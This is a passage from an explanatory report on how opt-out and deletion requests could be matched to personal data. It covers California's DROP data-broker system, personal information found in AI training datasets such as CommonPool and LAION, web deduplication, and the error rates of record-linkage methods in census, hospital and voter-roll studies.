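A broker that finds a match must delete all the data it holds about the person, including inferences such as their estimated income, except data the law exempts. It must also tell its contractors to do the same. If the identifier matches several people in its records, as a shared family phone number might, the broker keeps their data but must stop selling it.

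The broker then reports a status for each entry on its lists. Requesters can look up the results, which CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) defines. Some of them leave room for doubt:

| Status | What the broker reports | What the requester still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Record deleted | It found a match and deleted the non-exempt data | Whether it has another record with different details |
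| Record exempted | It found a match but may keep the data | Whether the exemption really applies |
| Record opted out of sale | Several people share the identifier | What data it still holds |
| Record not found | It found no match | Whether it has no data or failed to match it |
| Pending | It has not processed the request yet | When it will |

A request stays in force even if a broker finds no matching record. The broker must keep the list and check newly collected records against it before selling or sharing them. CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests* describes a broker that reports "not found", acquires the person's data months later, and must then delete it and correct the status. Brokers must also download new requests at least every 45 days and can face fines of $200 per person per day. An AI developer would need a similar ongoing check, because each new crawl could bring back a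 page it had already removed.

### From a 50% match to a 100% match

CalPrivacy's first draft, in April 2025, had a looser rule for lists that combined several details. A broker would have had to delete a record if more than 50% of the details matched. If the list used first name, last name, birth date and ZIP code, any three of the four would have been enough. CalPrivacy thought a match at that level made it likely enough that the record belonged to the requester.

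Many commenters disagreed, pointing to families that pass down a name, where a father and son at the same address would match on everything except birth date. Others said the rule was weaker than the one for ordinary deletion requests under California's main privacy law, which can require a company to match at least three pieces of information. CalPrivacy rejected that comparison because the two laws cover different data, but it still dropped the 50% threshold. CalPrivacy's *Final Statement of Reasons and Update to Informative Digest* (2025) says requiring all the details to match would reduce mistaken deletions.

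It also increases missed matches. Suppose four brokers each hold one of these invented records and receive Danielle's request:

| Record | Whose it is | Details that match | Draft rule | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All details correct | Danielle's | 4 of 4 | Delete | Delete |
| Surname misspelt "Jonson" | Danielle's | 3 of 4 | Delete | Missed match |
| Former ZIP code | Danielle's | 3 of 4 | Delete | Missed match |
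| Different birth date | Her aunt's, with the same name and ZIP code | 3 of 4 | False match | Keep |

The draft rule finds all three of Danielle's records but also deletes her aunt's, so recall is 100% and precision is 75%. The final rule makes no false match, but its recall falls to 33%. These numbers show only the direction of the change, because Danielle could recover the third record by entering her former ZIP code, and the brokers might find either missed record through her email address or phone number.

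The draft rule could also have prevented the deletion of Danielle's record. If one broker had held both her correct record and her aunt's, it would have matched her request to two people and had to stop selling both records without deleting either. One commenter suggested deleting the record with the most matching details, which would have solved this case.

A count of matching details is a crude measure because it gives a shared ZIP code the same weight as a shared birth date. Record linkage methods usually give more weight to agreements that are unlikely to happen by chance. But a broker can't weigh partial agreement when it has only a hash of all four details combined.

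The case for the stricter rule depends on how much harm a mistaken deletion does. Consumer Reports thought it did little, and CalPrivacy told commenters that people are less sensitive about losing data they never gave to a broker. On that view, the draft rule's extra false matches might have been worth accepting. But commenters said that some people rely on brokers sharing their data to get products and services, and someone matched by mistake never asked for their data to be deleted.

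An exact match can still be wrong, because a phone company may reassign a number that someone has given up. If Danielle has recently received such a number, she can prove that she controls it, but a broker may still list it only under the previous owner's name. The broker will then find an exact match and delete a stranger's record. The safeguard for shared identifiers doesn't help, because the broker's records connect the number to just one person. One commenter argued more generally that even a 100% match would delete too much when a list contained a single identifier.

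### What the first results measure

By early October 2026, more than 550,000 Californians had signed up for DROP, which covered over 650 registered brokers. CalPrivacy reported that for 99% of users, at least one broker had deleted their information, and that for 70%, 100 or more brokers had. It said these results covered the first three months of processing, although brokers had started only about two months earlier.

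Later figures were higher. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a column on the app company Sirveil's blog, quotes CalPrivacy as saying on 12 October that at least one broker had deleted information about 99.9% of users. By 24 November, DROP had more than 600,000 users, with an average of over 200 deletions each.

The results show that the system can process requests on a large scale and that many brokers are finding matches. But they come from the brokers' own reports, and they don't measure precision (how many of the deleted records belonged to the people who asked) or recall (how many of those people's records the brokers found). If 100 brokers deleted Danielle's data, the other 550 might have had none, or might have missed it because her name was misspelt.

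The average of 200 deletions may include several from the same broker. Tobin points out that the November announcement didn't explain how CalPrivacy counts a deletion. Brokers report a status for each identifier, so a broker that matched Danielle's email address and phone number could report two deletions.

Outside checks were still at an early stage. In June, The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) invited readers to help journalists test whether brokers comply. The law doesn't require independent audits until 2028.

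### Why crawled text is harder

DROP may keep some data away from AI developers, because a broker that deletes a record can't sell it to one later. Brokers must also now disclose whether they have shared data with developers of generative AI, according to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*. But CalPrivacy says it has no authority to make companies outside the Delete Act comply, so a deletion doesn't automatically reach a developer that bought the record earlier. A developer that trains on crawled pages and doesn't sell personal data would probably not count as a broker.

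DROP's matching method would also find little in crawled text. A broker's database stores names, birth dates and phone numbers in separate fields, grouped by person. Of these, a web page often includes only the name. If Helen were Californian and used DROP, none of her four mentions would match any of the six lists. The newspaper gives her age but not her date of birth. The directory has an old address but only her first initial, and the forum post doesn't have her surname.

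A developer could still use exact matching on pages that print an email address or phone number. This would probably make few false matches but miss most mentions of the person. The developer would also have to decide how much of a matching page to delete, because a university's contact page might list fifty people, whereas a broker's record for an email address is about one person.

To find the rest, the developer would need details such as Helen's employer, profession and past addresses. Writers describe these in too many ways for standardisation to work. For example, rules about capital letters and punctuation would not turn the university's official name into "the river lab". The developer would therefore need Helen's details in a readable form, and she would lose most of the protection that hashing gives Californians.

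Even a perfect match might not lead to deletion, because California's exemption for public information applies to brokers too. If the people-search site had taken Helen's old address from a public record, it could report "record exempted" and leave the page online for the next crawler to copy.

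## How one person's mentions are spread through crawled data

Crawled data often contains several copies of the same mention and may refer to one person by many names. Developers rarely publish their training data, so most of the evidence on what a matcher would have to search comes from open datasets, such as CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images that Hong and colleagues audited.

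### What the CommonPool audit found

In April 2025 the auditors downloaded a random 0.1% of the collection, or 12.8 million samples. They used text-recognition software to extract any words visible in the pictures. They then ran Microsoft's Presidio, a program that flags personal information, on those words and the captions.

| Type of information | Samples flagged in captions | Samples flagged in text inside images |
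|---|---|---|
| Name | 1.3 million | 3.3 million |
| Address | 370,000 | 1.4 million |
| Email address | 16,000 | 3,000 |
| Government ID number | 4,100 | 2,800 |

Many of Presidio's detections were false positives. It mistook random strings of letters and digits for ID or account numbers, for example, so the auditors used it only to pick out samples that they then checked by hand. The text-recognition program also missed text, finding only 68% of the words in a test on 100 images.

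To count résumés, the auditors searched the text inside the images for terms such as "curriculum vitae", which returned 3,634 images. They discarded the illegible, fake and irrelevant ones, leaving 805. They looked for each person on LinkedIn, on Facebook or in the news, and accepted a match only if the name and at least three other details agreed, such as job title, city and graduation year. They confirmed 168 résumés this way. For all of CommonPool, this gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 résumés, with 95% confidence. The audit's headline figure of "at least 136,000" is the lower end of that range. The true number is probably higher, because a keyword search misses some résumés and some applicants have no public profile.

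Some of the résumés also contained other people's details, including referees' phone numbers and children's dates of birth. If a referee opted out, the developer would have to find her details in someone else's résumé.

The estimate for faces comes from a random sample of 100,000 images. CommonPool's curators had used one face detector to decide what to blur, and the auditors ran a second, Amazon Rekognition, on the sample. Rekognition detected faces in 1,445 images where the curators' tool had found none. The auditors checked all 1,445 and found that 854 showed real people, while most of the others were drawings. At that rate, the blurring tool missed human faces in 100 to 119 million images across CommonPool. This estimate leaves out any faces that both detectors missed. Most of the faces were tiny, though, so many would be hard to recognise.

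The audit measures how much personal information the dataset contains, but not how much of it is about any one person. If Helen Marsh appeared in 50 of the 12.8 billion images, a random 0.1% sample would most likely include none of them. A developer acting on her request would have to search the whole collection.

### Deleting the original

The auditors traced a US social security number, visible in a picture of a military document, to a social media account in the person's name. CommonPool had collected the picture from a different site, so deleting the post would not have affected the dataset. Of the 168 confirmed résumés, 107 also came from image servers used by Bing and Pinterest, which often hold copies of pictures from other sites.

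By April 2025, 21.4% of the images in the sample would no longer download. About a third of the failures were dead links, and in about a fifth the website blocked access. The captions and web addresses for these images were still in CommonPool.

The medical photographs in LAION-5B, the older image dataset, show how this affects someone who asks for removal. Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022) describes how a Californian artist known as Lapine found two photographs of her face that her doctor had taken in 2013. She had authorised them only for private use. The doctor died in 2018, and Lapine suspects that someone stole the images from his files. She found them by uploading a recent photograph of herself to Have I Been Trained, which searches LAION-5B. A search for her name would have failed because nothing in the dataset linked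 it to the photographs.

A friend of Lapine's asked LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, how to remove the images. Romain Beaumont, a LAION engineer, advised asking the hosting website to take them down. That would prevent new downloads from that address, but it would not affect copies on other sites or copies people had already downloaded. When asked about Stability AI, which trained its image generator on LAION's data, Beaumont suggested distributing a list of unwanted web addresses that developers could choose to exclude. Such a list could reach many developers at once, but they could ignore it, and it would also show people where to find the pictures that others most wanted to hide.

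LAION had a removal form for Europeans, but The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample* reported that LAION accepted requests only for images linked to identifying data such as a name, which would probably have ruled out Lapine's. According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, people can now request the removal of an entry if the picture shows them. LAION deletes the entry from the copies it controls and from future releases, but says it cannot remove it from old releases that circulate through torrents.

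Fortune (2024) reported that Human Rights Watch had found at least 170 links to photographs and personal details of Brazilian children in LAION-5B. The photographs and details came from personal blogs and social media. The organisation considered the number a significant undercount.

### How much of the web is duplicated

Text datasets start out with so many copies that developers usually try to remove them before training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on an open language model, describes filtering 104 Common Crawl snapshots to remove spam, badly formed pages and text in languages other than English, which left 38.7 billion documents. Removing exact copies cut the number by 67%, to 12.8 billion, so each distinct text had appeared about three times on average. Many of the copies came from repeated crawls of the same page.

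The developers then looked for near-copies, such as an article that several sites had published with different headers. They used MinHash, which breaks each document into short overlapping sequences and estimates how many two documents share. This removed another 23%.

The amount of duplication depends on the source. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) found that 22.4% of documents in a collection of Armenian web pages were duplicates, compared with 0.9% in a Russian collection from the same crawler, and attributed the difference to how Armenian news outlets work. Someone in the Armenian news may therefore have many more copies to remove than someone in the Russian collection. Measured duplication also depends on earlier processing. *K2-V2* (2025) removed only about 17% of its documents as exact duplicates across a collection that included 99 Common Crawl snapshots, but it had already run a more local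 round of deduplication.

Many copies survive deduplication. To save memory, developers often split a dataset into parts and compare documents only within each part. *DataComp-LM* (2024) tested a dataset of 3.2 billion documents that its developers had already deduplicated in 100 parts. A single MinHash pass over the whole dataset would have removed 85% of what was left. Part of that 85% is due to the two rounds using different definitions of a duplicate.

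Other copies survive deduplication because they share only a passage with another page. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that repeated content, such as a quotation, often makes up only part of a document. If a blogger quoted one sentence about Helen from the flood story, comparing whole documents would probably not connect the two pages.

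Small changes can also make a copy harder to find. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) found that almost 30% of the passages repeated in The Pile, a widely used public text dataset, also had a version with up to four tokens (words or parts of words) changed. In a separate experiment, a model trained further on ten versions of a 100-token passage, each differing by four tokens, memorised the passage nearly as well as one trained on ten identical copies. A model could therefore still learn a sentence about Helen from altered copies after the exact ones were deleted.

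Developers may also want to keep some repetition, because pages that many sites copy tend to be better. According to *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025), many developers deliberately keep near-duplicates for this reason, and the report's own pipeline keeps several from each group. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a collection of Portuguese web text, keeps one document per group but gives it more weight in training if it had more copies.

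Deduplication can help with an opt-out, because a developer that finds one copy can use the same software to find others. It can also cause a removal to fail. Suppose a news aggregator reposted the flood story a month after the newspaper published it. *Olmo 3*'s developers keep the most recently crawled version of a near-duplicate, which could be the aggregator's. In that case, if Helen sent the newspaper's address, the developer would not find it in the finished dataset, even though the story was still there. If the developer instead deleted the newspaper's version before deduplicating, the aggregator's version would still be in the dataset.

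A developer could avoid both problems by recording which pages it grouped together. The software for *Fine PT-PT Web* has an option to keep every copy and label it with its group, so a developer could delete the whole group after matching one page. The developer would still need to check the result, because a page might resemble the flood story but have other text in place of the part about Helen.

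### One name, many people

A search for a person's name will also find any namesakes. In *We are not alone! (at least, most of us)*, Charpentier and Coulmont (2017) counted namesakes in a file of 7.8 million Ohio voters and found that half shared their first and last names with someone else in the file. They also estimated that 95.1% of people would have a namesake in a population of 320 million, about the size of the United States, by extrapolating from how quickly shared names become more common as a group grows.

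*Personal Names Popularity Estimation and its Application to Record Linkage* (Zhagorina, Braslavski and Gusev, 2018) tested how often an identical name means the same person. It used 20.6 million records from a Russian business registry, with taxpayer numbers to show which records were about the same person. The records formed 63.2 million pairs with the same first name, surname and patronymic (a middle name based on the father's first name). Only 32% of these pairs were about the same person, which is the precision a matcher would have if it accepted every identical name. A Russian full name is also more specific than a name like "Helen Marsh", which has no patronymic.

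Common names have a large effect on this result, because a name on 100 records produces 4,950 pairs, while a name on two records produces only one. An identical name is much stronger evidence that two records refer to the same person if the name is rare. Whether a name is unique also depends on the size of the group. In a random sample of 100,000 people from the registry, about 96% had a unique full name, but fewer than 75% had a unique combination of first name and surname.

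Initials make the problem worse. *Effect of forename string on author name disambiguation* (2021) compared authors' names in a bibliographic dataset and found that most pairs became ambiguous when every forename was cut to an initial. The "Marsh, H." in Helen's old directory entry could just as well refer to Henry or Hannah Marsh.

These studies count people or official records, but some people appear on the web far more often than others. In the CommonPool sample, Hong and colleagues found more than twice as many mentions of Donald Trump as of any other celebrity. If a novelist called Helen Marsh won a major prize, the hydrologist's share of mentions of that name could fall within weeks from 1% to a small fraction of that. The matcher's precision would also fall, even though the number of people called Helen Marsh had not changed.

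### One person, many names

People also appear under names that a search for their usual name would miss. Zhagorina and colleagues list misspellings, scanning errors, nicknames and different ways of writing a name in another alphabet. In their own paper, one author is Pavel Braslavski in the byline and "Braslavsky" in his email address. Helen might appear under a maiden name in an old school newsletter and under a username on a hiking forum.

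Sometimes a description replaces the name. According to Charpentier and Coulmont, people in small European villages often had the same official name, so neighbours relied on descriptions such as "John from the lake" or "the son of Jake". The state needed local officials who could say which John Martin was meant. Similarly, only regular readers of the forum know who "Helen from the river lab" is. A developer has no local official to ask, so to identify "the mayor's sister" in a newspaper story, it would need to know which town the story is about, who was mayor at the time and how many sisters the mayor had.

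### Four classes of mention

The way a page identifies someone largely determines what a matcher can do with it.

| Class | Example | What a matcher can do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique identifier | An email address that Helen supplied | Search for the exact text | Deleting other people's details from the same page |
| Full name with context | "Dr Helen Marsh", with her university | Compare the context with her details | Misjudging context that is thin or out of date |
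| Bare name | "Helen Marsh" in a list of race results | Judge by how rare the name is | Deleting namesakes' mentions or keeping hers |
| No name, or only a first name | "The mayor's sister" | Infer who it is from the rest of the text | Missing the mention entirely |

Relatively few mentions include a unique identifier. In CommonPool's captions, Presidio flagged about 80 times as many names as email addresses. Software that looks for anything resembling an identifier also makes many mistakes. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) estimated that only about 278,000 of the 1.28 million phone numbers its detector found in The Pile were real. These false matches matter less for an opt-out, because the developer can search for the exact number Helen gave.

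It may be harder to tell which part of a page is about a particular person. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in building a test set of names with their email addresses and phone numbers. Where several names appeared near an email address, the researchers kept the passage only if the address clearly belonged to one of the people named.

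If a page gives a full name with context, as the staff page and the flood story do, a matcher can use that context to judge whether the page refers to the requester. Software that recognises names can find possible mentions, but deciding which ones refer to the requester may take much more information. In the résumé audit, people needed three matching details besides the name, and they confirmed only 168 of 805 documents. A developer should do better with details from the requester, since the auditors had only public profiles to compare. But a news story usually says much less about a person than a résumé does.

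When a mention gives only a name, the matcher has nothing else to compare. Zhagorina and colleagues handled this by estimating how many people had each name and linking identical records only if the name probably belonged to one person. A developer could do the same for opt-outs, but how many mentions it could remove would then depend on how rare the requester's name is. Someone with a very rare name could have almost every name-only mention removed. For Helen, the developer would have to either leave her race results in the dataset or delete the marathon runner's too.

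The forum post is even harder to find because it gives only her first name. Even if the developer knew to search for "Helen" near "river lab" or "depression", each combination would also bring up posts about other people. Writers may leave out a surname because the subject is sensitive, so these could be among the mentions people most want removed.

A photograph is easiest to find if its caption names the person. Among the 854 CommonPool images with faces that the blurring tool had missed, only 52 had a name in the caption or the picture, so a search for names would not find 94% of them. Photo metadata sometimes includes a full name, but it may be the photographer's. A face search can find pictures without names, as it did for Lapine, but the developer would need a photograph of the requester and would have to scan the faces of everyone else in the dataset.

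## How record linkage works and how often it errs

A page with the surname Marsh is more likely than a random page to be about Helen, and more likely still if it also gives her town or year of birth. Record linkage turns each of these clues into a number and adds the numbers up. In *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), Fellegi and Sunter set out the standard method, which many linkage programs still build on. They designed it for files whose records all have the same fields, such as name, age and address.

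### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a people-search company holds 100 million records, each about a different person, and one of them is Helen's. Every record has fields for surname, first name, birth year and town. Helen gives the same four details in her opt-out request, and the company wants to find her record.

The first step is usually *blocking*, which means comparing only records that already have something in common. Without it, the number of comparisons soon becomes unmanageable. Fellegi and Sunter point out that two files of 100,000 records each produce 10 billion pairs. If 550,000 people opted out, about as many as had signed up for DROP by early October, comparing each of them with 100 million records would take 55 trillion comparisons. A program that blocks on surname compares Helen's details only with records under the name Marsh, so if the company has her under a maiden name,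 the program never checks that record.

Within each block, the program compares two records field by field. The result for a field can be as simple as "agrees", "disagrees" or "missing". It can also be more detailed, such as "the surname agrees and is Brown" or "the city agrees but the street doesn't". Two probabilities determine how much each result counts:

- *m* is the probability that a field agrees if both records are about the same person. It is below 1 because people move, change their names and make typing errors.
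- *u* is the probability that a field agrees if the records are about different people. It measures coincidence, so it is higher for common surnames than for rare ones.

A field that agrees has a weight of log₂(*m*/*u*), and one that disagrees has a weight of log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. A missing field has a weight of zero. Each point of weight doubles the odds that the records match, so ten points multiply them by about a thousand.

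With some invented values for Helen, the weights are:

| Field | *m* | *u* | *m*/*u* | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | +9.9 | −4.3 |
| Birth year | 0.98 | 1/70 | 68.6 | +6.1 | −5.6 |
| Town | 0.8 | 0.0005 | 1,600 | +10.6 | −2.3 |
| First name | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | +6.6 | −4.3 |

Agreement on town is the strongest evidence that two records belong to the same person, because only one in 2,000 other people lives in that town. But people often move, so a different town is the weakest evidence against a match.

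If the fields are independent, the program can multiply the ratios or, equivalently, add the weights. Suppose a record agrees with Helen's surname, birth year and town but has no first name. The combined ratio is 950 × 68.6 × 1,600, or about 104 million, and the total weight is 26.6. Before the comparison, the odds that any given record was Helen's were 1 in 100 million. Multiplying those odds by the ratio gives about 1.04 to 1, so even with a ratio this large, there is only a 51% chance that the record is hers.

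Counting the expected false matches gives the same answer. The probability that a stranger's record agrees with Helen's details on all three fields is 0.001 × 1/70 × 0.0005, or about 1 in 140 million, so the company should expect about 0.7 such records among 100 million strangers. The probability that Helen's own record agrees on all three is 0.74, so a record that agrees is almost as likely to be a stranger's as hers.

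A first name that also agrees multiplies the odds by 95 and raises the chance to 99%. Other combinations do much worse:

| What the record shows | Total weight | Chance that it is Helen's |
|---|---|---|
| All four fields agree | 33.2 | 99% |
| First name missing, the rest agree | 26.6 | 51% |
| First name differs, the rest agree | 22.3 | 5% |
| Town differs, the rest agree | 20.2 | 1% |
| Surname differs, the rest agree | 19.0 | 0.5% |

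If the company still lists the town Helen left nine years ago, the estimated chance that the record is hers is only 1%, because about 14 strangers elsewhere should share her full name and birth year. A rule that, like DROP's, requires every detail to match would find her record only when all four fields agree, which happens 71% of the time with these values.

### Two thresholds and a human reviewer

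Fellegi and Sunter use two thresholds to classify each pair by its total weight. Pairs above the upper threshold become links, pairs below the lower one become non-links, and people review the pairs in between. If the company accepted records with at least a 90% chance of being Helen's and rejected those with less than 10%, its thresholds would be weights of about 29.7 and 23.4. It would accept the record on which all four fields agree and send the one without a first name to a reviewer.

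Fellegi and Sunter let the operator choose what share of non-matches the program may wrongly link and what share of true matches it may wrongly reject. They proved that, for any such choice, ranking pairs by *m*/*u* leaves the fewest pairs for people to review. The first share is a false-positive rate, so even a limit of one in a million would let the company accept 100 strangers' records for Helen alone.

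Fellegi and Sunter warned that linkage is of doubtful use if many pairs need human review, because review is expensive. Research assistants on one census project made four or five links a minute. At that speed, checking all 10,000 candidates in the earlier "Helen Marsh" search example would take one person about a week of full-time work.

The company also has to find *m* and *u*, either by calculating them from known name frequencies and typical error rates or by estimating them from patterns of agreement in the files themselves. Both methods usually assume that the fields are independent among matches and among non-matches. This assumption often fails because families stay in one place. If Marshes were ten times as common in Helen's town as elsewhere, the 51% chance would fall to 9%.

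### A dispute about census records

Economists link old censuses to follow people's lives over several decades. Because the names are public, other researchers can check the results. Bailey, Cole and colleagues (2020), in *How Well Do Automated Linking Methods Perform?*, tested four widely used methods on the birth certificates of 42,869 boys from Ohio and North Carolina. Each method searched for the boys in the 1940 US census by name, age and state of birth. Trained reviewers had already searched for them by hand. When a method's link differed from theirs, two reviewers compared it with the hand-made link and other close candidates, without knowing which was which.

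The reviewers rejected 15% to 37% of the programs' links, depending on the method, which puts precision between 63% and 85%. The programs also failed to find 63% to 79% of the boys. About 15 percentage points of that were unavoidable because some boys had died or emigrated and census takers had missed others. Among the boys who could be found, recall was roughly 25% to 44%.

One method's strict setting linked 28% of the boys, with 15% of the links wrong, while its loose setting linked 46%, with 37% wrong. The loose setting raised the share of boys linked correctly only from about 24% to 29%, and most of the extra links were wrong.

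Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues (2019), economists who had developed several of these methods, came to a more favourable conclusion. In *Automated Linking of Historical Data*, they report that some methods have "false positive rates" below 5%, by which they mean the share of links that are wrong, or 1 minus precision.

Some of the evidence comes from FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people build family trees and attach census records to their ancestors. One standard method linked about 11 million men between the 1910 and 1920 censuses. FamilySearch users had also linked 3.39 million of these men, and had chosen the same record as the method for 95% of them. But this comparison leaves out the more than 7 million men whom users had not linked, and men whose descendants research them may be easier to link than others. FamilySearch's software also suggests records to users, so the users'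 links are not purely human work.

In another test, Abramitzky and colleagues used two transcriptions of the 1940 census by different genealogy organisations. The page and line numbers showed which entries were about the same person. The programs linked 43% to 67% of people, and 98% to 100% of the links were correct, even though the two transcriptions often spelt surnames differently. But everyone in one transcription was also in the other, whereas in Bailey's study a program could link a boy who was missing from the 1940 census to a stranger who was the only good candidate.

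Abramitzky and colleagues also object that Bailey and colleagues treated a program's link as wrong whenever the human reviewers had made no link. In the published version of Bailey's study, reviewers rechecked such links before counting them as errors, which answers part of the objection. But they had been trained to reject any link they weren't completely certain of, so some rejected links may have been right.

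Bailey and colleagues also ran a test that didn't depend on reviewers. They added typical spelling and age errors to the boys' records and mixed them with records of boys born in neighbouring states, so they knew every correct answer. Error rates for most methods were only slightly lower than before, so overcautious reviewers probably don't explain most of the errors.

The two teams' results are much closer on a third dataset, of Union Army veterans from the American Civil War. Genealogists had traced these men to the 1900 census using pension files, gravestones and obituaries. In Abramitzky's tests, methods with 5% to 10% of their links wrong found 10% to 30% of the true matches, while methods that found 50% to 60% of the true matches had 15% to 30% of their links wrong.

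People who saw only the veterans' names, birth years and birthplaces did about as well as the programs. They found 63% of the true matches, and about 25% of their links were wrong. So the genealogists' main advantage was probably the extra information. Bailey and colleagues similarly found that rejecting links with conflicting middle initials cut one method's share of wrong links from 25% to 20% and barely increased missed matches. A developer handling opt-outs would probably gain more by asking for another useful detail than by having people review the same few details.

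### Much lower error rates in hospitals

Health researchers have achieved far better results. In *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data*, Harron, Doidge and colleagues (2017) linked babies' birth records to their mothers' delivery records in a database of English hospital admissions. They checked the links against separate computer systems at 15 maternity units, which stored the mother's and baby's NHS numbers (unique patient identifiers) together. These systems provided the correct match for 72,817 babies. The program found 98.7% of the true matches, and 0.9% of the links it made were wrong.

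The task was easier than linking a birth certificate to a census taken decades later. Both records described the same birth at the same hospital, so the program could compare details such as admission dates, the length of the pregnancy and the type of delivery. Almost every baby's mother was in the database. Even so, a rule requiring exact agreement on six details had linked only 42% of the babies in the wider project. Comparing more details and allowing some to disagree raised this to 98%.

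Researchers often have no such answer key. *Linking data on women in public family law court proceedings* describes how a team linked court records to mental health records in South London, then read the clinical notes of 100 linked women. The notes confirmed 95 of the links and left five uncertain. This is good evidence of high precision but not of high recall. Checking a sample of the pages a developer had matched to Helen would have the same limitation.

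Contradictions can also expose false matches. In *Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage of Deidentified Records Within a Public Health Surveillance System*, Australian researchers looked for linked patients whose antibody tests for HIV or hepatitis C contradicted each other. They assumed that every contradiction came from a wrong link rather than a laboratory error. A developer could look for matched pages that give different birth dates for Helen, but this check would not find missed matches either.

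### Crosscheck and the voter rolls

The Interstate Crosscheck Program used record linkage to find registrations that US states might remove from their voter rolls, so its errors had similar consequences to a mistaken opt-out. Participating states pooled their rolls, and the program flagged pairs of registrations from different states that shared a first name, surname and birth date. In 2012 it processed more than 45 million records and flagged over a million.

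For *One Person, One Vote* (2020), Goel, Meredith and colleagues obtained the list of 100,140 pairs that Crosscheck gave Iowa that year. For 34,900 pairs, both states had the last four digits of the voter's Social Security number. The digits differed in 8,913 of these pairs (about 26%), so each of those pairs was two people with the same name and birth date. The other 25,987 pairs were almost certainly duplicate registrations, since two strangers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing the last four digits.

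Crosscheck was also meant to catch people who voted twice, but its matches were nearly useless for that purpose. In 1,483 of the pairs, both registrations had been used to vote, but the digits differed in 1,476 of these. A match on name and birth date correctly identified a duplicate registration about 74% of the time, but only 0.5% of the time when both registrations had been used to vote. The same matching rule gave such different results because the base rates differ, since far more people leave an old registration behind when they move than vote twice.

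Correct matches could also do harm. Crosscheck advised states to cancel the older of two registrations when the Social Security digits matched and the middle names were consistent. Among the Iowa pairs with matching digits, Goel and colleagues found 2,542 in which the person voted using only the older registration, compared with seven apparent double votes. Cancelling the older registrations would have put more than 300 legitimate votes at risk for every double vote it prevented.

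Under Indiana's looser rule, officials were to cancel the older registration if only the name and birth date matched. For the Iowa pairs with known digits, this rule would have put about 800 legitimate votes at risk per double vote, because it would also have affected different people who shared a name and birth date.

The study also shows how badly the independence assumption can fail. People with the same first name are often close in age, and some names are more common among people born at a certain time of year, such as June among women born in June. More people therefore share a name and birth date by coincidence than would if the two were independent. To estimate double voting nationwide, Goel and colleagues counted voting records that shared a name and birth date and subtracted the number they expected by coincidence. In their main sample, this left about 22,000 double votes. An earlier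 method that didn't allow for changing fashions in first names would have left about 200,000.

### Why the results differ so much

The measured share of wrong links ranges from almost none to more than 99%:

| Records linked | How the researchers knew the truth | Share of links that were wrong | Share of true matches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth certificates and the 1940 census (Bailey and colleagues) | Blind review by trained people | 15–37% | 63–79%, including about 15 points for boys nobody could have found |
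| Union Army records and the 1900 census (Abramitzky and colleagues) | Links made by genealogists | About 5–30% | About 40–90% |
| Two transcriptions of the 1940 census (Abramitzky and colleagues) | Page and line numbers | 0–2% | 33–57% |
| Babies and mothers in English hospitals (Harron and colleagues) | NHS numbers | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Voter registrations in Iowa and other states (Goel and colleagues) | Last four digits of social security numbers | 26% for duplicate registrations, 99.5% for double votes | Not measured |

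Much of the difference comes from the amount of information available for matching. A hospital has many details about a birth, while the census programs had only a name, an age and a birthplace.

The accuracy of that information matters too. Bailey and colleagues cite a comparison of two counts of St. Louis, both from the 1880 census, in which nearly 46% of first names did not match exactly. Errors also occur without old handwriting. Bailey and colleagues cite a test on modern administrative records, checked against social security numbers, in which methods similar to one of theirs got 19% to 23% of links wrong.

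Error rates also depend on how many people appear in both files. Goel and colleagues cite tests in which one linkage model made more errors when the overlap between two files fell from 50% to 20%. In their own search for double votes, the overlap was below 1%. The overlap is also low for an opt-out, because one person's records are a tiny fraction of the data the developer has to search.

Finally, the operator chooses how strictly to match records. A developer could truthfully report that 95% of its matches were correct while missing most of a requester's records, as the strictest methods did with the Union Army veterans.

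### Whose records go wrong

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Fellegi and Sunter accounted for name changes in *m*, but used a single probability for everyone. In many countries, women change their surnames far more often than men. If half the people in a group had changed surname since a record was made, a different surname should reduce the total by only about 1 point. A program that used Helen's value of 0.95 for everyone would subtract 4.3 points and miss many of these people.

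The census studies can't show how large this effect is because they mostly leave women out. Bailey and colleagues excluded girls, who typically took a new surname at marriage and were then hard to find. Abramitzky and colleagues also linked men, and note that most similar studies can systematically link only men.

Errors in transcribing names affect some groups more than others. The two transcriptions of the 1940 census disagreed on 17% to 32% of surnames, depending on birthplace, with more disagreement for people born in Italy. Many of the transcribers spoke English and were probably less familiar with Italian names. Names from other alphabets are likely to cause similar problems.

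Programs sometimes compare how names sound, to allow for spelling differences. Soundex, a code from the early twentieth century, treats Smith and Smyth as the same name, but also Meyer and Moore. In Bailey's tests, switching from plain spelling to Soundex raised the share of wrong links by about a third on average. It also reduced the number of correct links, because more people had identical codes and the programs could no longer distinguish them.

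Common surnames make matches less certain even when they are spelled correctly. If Helen's surname were Smith, and Smith were ten times as common as Marsh, a record that agreed on all four fields would have a 91% chance of being hers instead of 99%. Without the first name, the chance would be 9% instead of 51%. Many programs avoid false matches by not linking people whose details aren't unique. In the test with two transcriptions, this accounted for about 55% of the people the programs failed to link. People from communities where a few surnames are very common would be missed especially often.

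In Harron's study of hospital records, white babies made up 68% of the correct links but 56% of the missed matches. The researchers attribute much of the error to poor data. Birthweight was missing from 12% of correctly linked records, compared with 78% of the missed ones. The effect was small in absolute terms because few babies were missed. But Harron and colleagues cite systematic reviews of other linkage studies, which found that linkage often misses vulnerable and hard-to-reach people, and that the risk varies with age, gender, ethnicity, deprivation and health.

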